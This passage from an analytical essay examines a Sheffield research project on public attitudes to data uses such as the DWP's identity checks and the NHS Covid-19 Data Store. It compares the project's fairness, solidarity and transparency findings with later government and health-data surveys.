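The Trust Hub shows why they have a point. Suppose the DWP asks for extra proof of identity whenever someone logs in at an unusual time. The rule is fair in the sense that it treats everyone the same, but a claimant on rotating shifts will face extra checks far more often than one with regular hours. The DWP could adjust the rule until both groups faced extra checks equally often, which would meet one common technical standard of fairness. Claimants would still have no say in whether the department monitors how they type, and people who don't need benefits would avoid the monitoring altogether. A test that only compares groups of claimants can't detect that problem.

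Kennedy and colleagues reply that these criticisms come from specific cultural contexts and rarely consider what people mean by words like "fairness" in everyday life. Their 112 participants saw fairness and equity as interwoven. They conclude that it matters who gets to define what is fair, and that scholars should rethink what counts as "talking data politics". For instance, someone who says that an online system is unfair on people without computers is talking about inequality, even if they don't use academic terms.

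The quotations in *What ifs*, which come from the same set of interviews and focus groups, only partly fit this. Tahira and Kerry judged systems by how they would affect people with fewer advantages. But Jill seems to use "unfair" to mean inaccurate, since a mistaken alert could upset any child, rich or poor. If people use the word both ways, the critics are right that it has no single meaning.

The finding also leaves much of the case for equity intact. D'Ignazio and Klein advise people who build data systems, and an organisation can pass a narrow test of fairness whatever the public means by the word. Kennedy and her colleagues have a stronger case for keeping the word "fairness" in public debate. If people expect fairness to include equity, an organisation that promises "fair" data uses and delivers only equal treatment gives them less than they expect.

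### Everyday data solidarity

Kennedy and colleagues propose that linking fairness with equity is a kind of "everyday data solidarity". The term seems to describe people judging a data use, in ordinary conversation, by what it would do to others as well as to themselves.

The idea differs from the "data solidarity" that El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack propose for governing data in *Data solidarity*. They argue that policy should focus more on how organisations use data than on the type of data, and should actively support uses that create public value. Their solidarity is a principle for institutions, whereas the everyday kind is an attitude people express when they talk.

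Solidarity usually implies some willingness to act with others, and there is less evidence of that. When Davies asked the 2022 panel whether participants had imagined people acting collectively over data, the team answered that this was more a "utopian ideal" the team itself had projected onto what participants said. Participants who talked about taking action mostly meant individual resistance, such as refusing to use a biometric register at a sports club. Ditchfield and colleagues observe that participants thought about the effects of data uses, not the effects of their own actions.

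"Concern for others" would be a safer description, though even that may somewhat overstate it, because people probably want to sound considerate in front of a researcher or a focus group. A tougher test would be whether they'd accept a slower log-in so that someone else could log in at all.

### Worrying about groups one doesn't belong to

People from different groups shared this concern, according to the University of Sheffield. They worried, for example, that people without the right technology at home would be shut out of data-driven systems. One participant wanted systems to be inclusive "for all communities".

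Davies took a stronger claim from the panel, that people from one disadvantaged group were often more concerned about a different disadvantaged group than about their own. The published examples are more mixed. Tahira worried about people in a worse position than her own, but Ellis and Matthew feared the persecution of LGBTQ+ people, a group they belong to. Huso was somewhere in between, because she spoke about "our community" but apparently not about her own internet access. Much of the difference probably came from the systems they were discussing, since a benefits log-in mainly affects claimants, while a hostile government could use records of sexuality directly against Ellis or Matthew.

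The survey is consistent with concern being shared across groups, since attitudes varied little except by age. Taylor and colleagues placed 37% of disabled people and 36% of other respondents in the Critical class, and 36% of both LGBTQ+ and heterosexual respondents. If only people at particular risk worried about data uses, the gaps should have been larger. The class figures don't show whom people were worried about, but several interview participants said they were worried for other people.

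The interviews are weak evidence of what people who aren't disadvantaged themselves think, though, because only about 17 of the 112 participants belonged to none of the groups the team counted. Lewis, a white heterosexual man in work with no long-term conditions, was probably one of them, and he worried about hackers.

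## What the project recommended and how it compares with other evidence

The team turned these concerns into advice in its 2022 final report. As the University of Sheffield summarised it, better explanations wouldn't be enough, and organisations had to change what they do with data. The report and Kennedy's comments on it called for public bodies and policy-makers to:

- remove harms to people from disadvantaged and minority groups, and make sure that data uses serve the public or social interest
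- stop some data uses altogether, such as those that deepen inequalities
- review public sector data systems, especially those from which companies can profit, and consider other ways of delivering them.

Kennedy conceded that the last of these would be hard, because a few global companies dominate the market for such services.

After the first survey, the University of Sheffield reported that the team wanted organisations to consider avoiding practices that consistently concern the public, such as sharing health data in ways that let companies profit. By 2022 the advice had changed, and Kennedy's reason for stopping a data use was that it did harm. Public concern doesn't always match harm, since people may worry about a harmless system or be unaware of a harmful one.

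The project shows that many people fear data uses will hurt disadvantaged groups, but it does not show which systems actually do. To find out, the DWP would need to know, for instance, who fails its identity checks and what happens to them afterwards.

Even with that information, someone would have to weigh one group's interests against another's. The DWP released Confirm Your Identity earlier than planned because the Covid-19 lockdowns made online identity checks more urgent. If the system shut out some claimants with poor internet access, stopping it would have left other claimants unable to prove their identity from home. Whether to stop, repair or keep it would depend on how many people were in each group, how badly each would suffer, and whether they had an alternative.

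The advice on companies involves a political judgement. Only one in ten people were unconcerned about commercial involvement in public services, which is a good reason to look for alternatives. But the published results don't show whether people would accept a slower or more expensive service in exchange. It is reasonable to think public bodies should respect such a common view even then, but a survey can't establish that principle.

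Kennedy also predicted that the public would stay concerned if organisations didn't change, however well they communicated. That is plausible, but it is less certain that change would reduce concern. Oman and colleagues say only that perceptions "may" improve. People would have to hear about the changes and believe what they heard, so the advice to change also depends partly on good communication.

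### Trying to make six systems transparent

The team had itself tried to communicate well when it wrote its accounts of the six data uses, a process Bates and colleagues describe. For the BBC and DWP systems, researchers interviewed data scientists, technical architects and project leads, and read technical documents. Team members with a background in information science turned this material into written descriptions and rough diagrams, and a designer who also researches data drew the final visualisations. The team also had to agree on what technical terms meant, decide which details mattered, and ask its contacts follow-up questions.

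The team found the NHS Covid-19 Data Store hard to understand because the official information kept changing. In April 2020 the NHS promised on a website that organisations would use the data only for Covid-19 purposes. By June it also allowed for uses that would benefit the population, but didn't explain what they were or when they might happen. Some of the pages later disappeared. The government clarified the role of private companies only after a lawsuit from openDemocracy, a news website, and even then the team struggled to work out which data the companies could see and for how long.

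Confirm Your Identity was hard to describe for more innocent reasons. DWP staff were confident that it was secure and legal, but they couldn't always explain how it worked at the other organisations involved, because that wasn't part of their jobs. Staff at the DWP and the BBC also gave inconsistent accounts of how their organisations might use data in future.

Some of the team's difficulties therefore came from organisations withholding information, and others arose because nobody had complete information. A law that forces departments to release documents won't help much if nobody has written them. Bates and colleagues describe their aim as "greying through" the black boxes, because they expected to make the systems only partly visible.

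### The seven proposals

Bates and colleagues drew on this experience to propose what they call socially meaningful transparency, which means explaining data systems in ways that are useful to different publics and to society, as well as to individual users. They make seven proposals:

1. Reduce the gap between what organisations know about their data systems and what outsiders such as researchers, journalists and the public know.
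2. Discuss with outsiders which parts of a system to explain.
3. Help people understand a system's possible effects on society, including harms, and how these may change.
4. Avoid confusing people with too much, too little or overly complex information.
5. Be open about what is uncertain.
6. Recognise that organisations can explain a system at any stage, from first proposal to daily use.
7. Provide the money, time and expertise that all this needs.

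Bates and colleagues' first and most concrete proposal is a law requiring organisations to publish lists of the data systems they use or are developing. They also want stronger legal rights to information about particular systems. A parliamentary committee asked the UK government in 2018 to list its significant algorithms, the government published a transparency standard for algorithms in 2021, and Amsterdam and Helsinki have public registers. Bates and colleagues would extend such lists to systems without algorithms. A register of algorithms might have missed Confirm Your Identity, for example.

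Davies, who heard an early version of the proposals in 2022, asked who would take responsibility for delivering them, since powerful organisations may not want the scrutiny. Bates and colleagues' best answer is a legal duty. They also suggest informed deliberation with the public at different stages of a system's development, so that people could object before an organisation has spent most of its budget.

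The other proposals are sensible but harder to enforce. For example, it would be difficult to decide whether a department had broken a rule against giving "too much" information. Bates and colleagues also don't test whether such accounts help people understand more than ordinary ones do. They want to help non-commercial outsiders, but companies can read a public register too. Bates and colleagues themselves note that firms may exploit information released for transparency.

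### Why ask for transparency if it won't reassure people?

The team asks for more transparency while denying that it will remove people's concerns. These positions are consistent if the purpose of transparency is to let people judge a system, whether or not they end up approving of it. Someone who learned in June 2020 that the Covid-19 store might have other uses could reasonably have become more worried. They could also have written to their MP about it, which they couldn't have done without the information. Bates and colleagues similarly argue that public understanding is necessary for democratic decisions about data.

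They don't stick entirely to this purpose, because they also borrow a definition of transparency as helping people "understand and become comfortable with" a system's strengths and limitations. That brings back some of the hope for reassurance that Taylor and colleagues criticise in the deficit model. Oman and colleagues take a middle position. They doubt that more information will necessarily bring more understanding, but think it may help to address people's actual worries, including what might go wrong and how a system might change.

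Research on the National Data Library, a planned government scheme to make public sector data easier to use, offers a partial test. The research company Ipsos held ten online focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025 for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *National Data Library Report* (2026) describes how researchers explained that the library would help people access data held elsewhere and wouldn't be one central store. This eased some concerns, but participants often went back to thinking of it as a central store. Some also refused to believe that government departments currently share very little data, and one asked for proof.

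DSIT's *National Data Library report* (2026), a short online summary of the same research, mentions the increased comfort but not the persistent disbelief, though both matter. Explanation seems to reassure some people, and the Sheffield team would be wrong to rule that out, but it works less well on people who don't trust whoever is explaining. The research can't show how large either effect would be for a real system, because it used hypothetical scenarios and had no comparison group that went without the explanation.

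### How official surveys compare

The government runs a regular survey on similar questions. It began with the *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022) from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports the fourth wave, which surveyed 4,947 people online in July and August 2024, and a smaller telephone sample of people who use little digital technology.

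The tracker's results match the Sheffield survey's on profit and inequality. In the fourth wave, 54% listed organisations selling data for profit among the greatest risks of data use, and only 31% agreed that data use benefits all groups in society equally. Far more people trusted the NHS to act in their best interest (85%, down slightly from 89% in the first two waves) than trusted the government to do so (38%). But people can trust the NHS and still object to its partners, as with the Covid-19 Data Store.

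DSIT tested this more directly with an experiment. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary scenarios in which one organisation passed personal data to another, and chose the scenario they preferred. DSIT estimated from these choices that the identity of the two organisations accounted for over 70% of people's preferences, safeguards for 15% and the purpose for 12%. People liked scenarios involving the NHS best and those involving big technology companies least, especially when the companies were receiving the data.

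The experiment supports the Sheffield team's advice to reconsider commercial involvement. It can't test the advice to stop some data uses, because respondents couldn't reject both scenarios. The figure for purpose may be low because DSIT described purposes only in general terms, such as measuring the quality of an organisation's work. People in the Sheffield survey worried little about the use of data to manage Covid-19, which is a much more specific purpose. The percentages also depend on the options, because people have more to disagree about in a list that runs from the NHS to big technology companies than in a list of safeguards that all sound sensible.

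DSIT (2026) has since published a larger survey, the Public Engagement Survey, which 30,698 people answered between November 2025 and March 2026. The table compares results from all three surveys.

| Survey | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, 2020 | Collecting and analysing data can be good for society | 52% agreed |
| DSIT tracker, 2024 | Collecting and analysing data is good for society | 44% agreed |
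| DSIT engagement survey, 2025–26 | Collecting and analysing data is good for society | 64% agreed |
| Sheffield, 2020 | A statement in favour of companies profiting from personal data | 60% disagreed |
| DSIT engagement survey, 2025–26 | Businesses using data to uncover patterns and trends | 54% comfortable |
| DSIT engagement survey, 2025–26 | Businesses using data to make better decisions and deliver services | 77% comfortable |

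Because of differences in wording and recruitment, the first three rows don't show that approval fell and then rose by 20 percentage points. The Sheffield statement was easier to accept because people could agree that data "can be" good even if they thought it usually wasn't. The two DSIT surveys used almost the same question but recruited respondents differently. The tracker's main sample was online, while invitations to the engagement survey were sent to random addresses and people could also answer on paper.

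Including people who are offline explains little of the gap. In the tracker, 56% of the telephone sample agreed that data is good for society, compared with 44% online. If offline people make up about 5% of adults, adding them would raise the total by less than one percentage point. It is more likely that people who answer a letter from the government are more favourable to institutions than people who take web surveys. About a fifth of those invited by letter responded. Opinion may also have become more favourable, since agreement in the tracker had already risen from 40% to 44% between 2022 and 2023.

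Differences in wording could explain most of the seemingly sharper conflict in the last three rows. "Deliver services" mentions a benefit to the customer but not the profit, while the Sheffield statement was about profit. Within the engagement survey alone, changing the stated purpose changed comfort with businesses by 23 points. The 77% therefore doesn't refute the Sheffield finding, which doesn't mean that most people object to businesses using data at all.

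### Health data in 2026

The most recent comparison is Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, which reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults about health data. In the survey, 89% of respondents were comfortable with the use of their own health data, but 49% of all respondents said it depended on the situation. About half supported the NHS working with universities and research organisations, but only 35% supported it working with technology companies.

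A third of respondents remembered news about Palantir. Of these, 41% said it had made them more likely to opt out of sharing their data, or to stay opted out, while 29% said it hadn't. But they were almost evenly divided on whether it had made them more supportive of the use of patient data. Coverage of a controversial company may lead people to protect their own records without changing their view of patient data use in general.

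Understanding Patient Data also found that people who use the NHS app and look at their records tend to know more about how the NHS uses data, but that greater awareness doesn't necessarily bring greater support. This fits the Sheffield team's case against the deficit model, though it is a weaker result than finding that the most aware people are the most critical. But respondents from ethnic minorities were more aware of data uses and also more supportive in several areas. The relationship between awareness and attitudes may therefore differ between groups and between kinds of data.

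### What people worry about at home

Surveys like these ask people about organisations, so they can't show how often anyone thinks about the subject unprompted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took a different approach in *Data Lives* (2023), for which researchers spoke to 30 people and spent five to seven hours with each of eight of them. *Data Lives* (2024) included eight more of these long visits and 18 interviews, and 13 people from the first year took part again.

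Participants worried mostly about people close to home. They disliked neighbours' video doorbells, and one had been blackmailed. James and his flatmates, whose bikes had been stolen, put more effort into protecting their possessions than their data. Attitudes to organisations had hardly changed since the first year. This suggests that the concern in the Sheffield surveys is often sincere but not especially pressing, and that people express it when a researcher raises the subject.

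In other ways the interviews support the Sheffield findings. Participants were more interested in an organisation's underlying motive for collecting data than in its stated purpose, which would help explain why commercial profit bothers people even when a service is useful. Some felt they had to hand over data to get housing or healthcare, especially as living costs rose, which resembles digital resignation. Participants rarely treated legally sensitive categories of data differently unless they already feared discrimination, as Ellis and Matthew did in the Sheffield interviews.

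### Who has used the research

The clearest documented use of the project's work is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Who Cares What the Public Think* (2022), which quotes the project's 2020 review. The institute described its paper as a "curated overview" of research that had informed its policy positions, not an exhaustive synthesis. The quotation shows that the institute found the Sheffield review useful, but it isn't an independent test of the findings.

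Aidan Peppin, who led the institute's research on public participation, went further in the university's announcement of the final report, saying the project's evidence had informed the institute's call for public participation in future data regulation. His endorsement carries some weight because he worked on the same questions, but the Nuffield Foundation funded both the institute and the project, so he wasn't a disinterested observer.

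His statement is evidence that the research influenced what one organisation asked for, but not that it changed government policy. The UK's algorithmic transparency standard isn't evidence of that either, because the government published it in 2021, before Bates and colleagues made their proposals.
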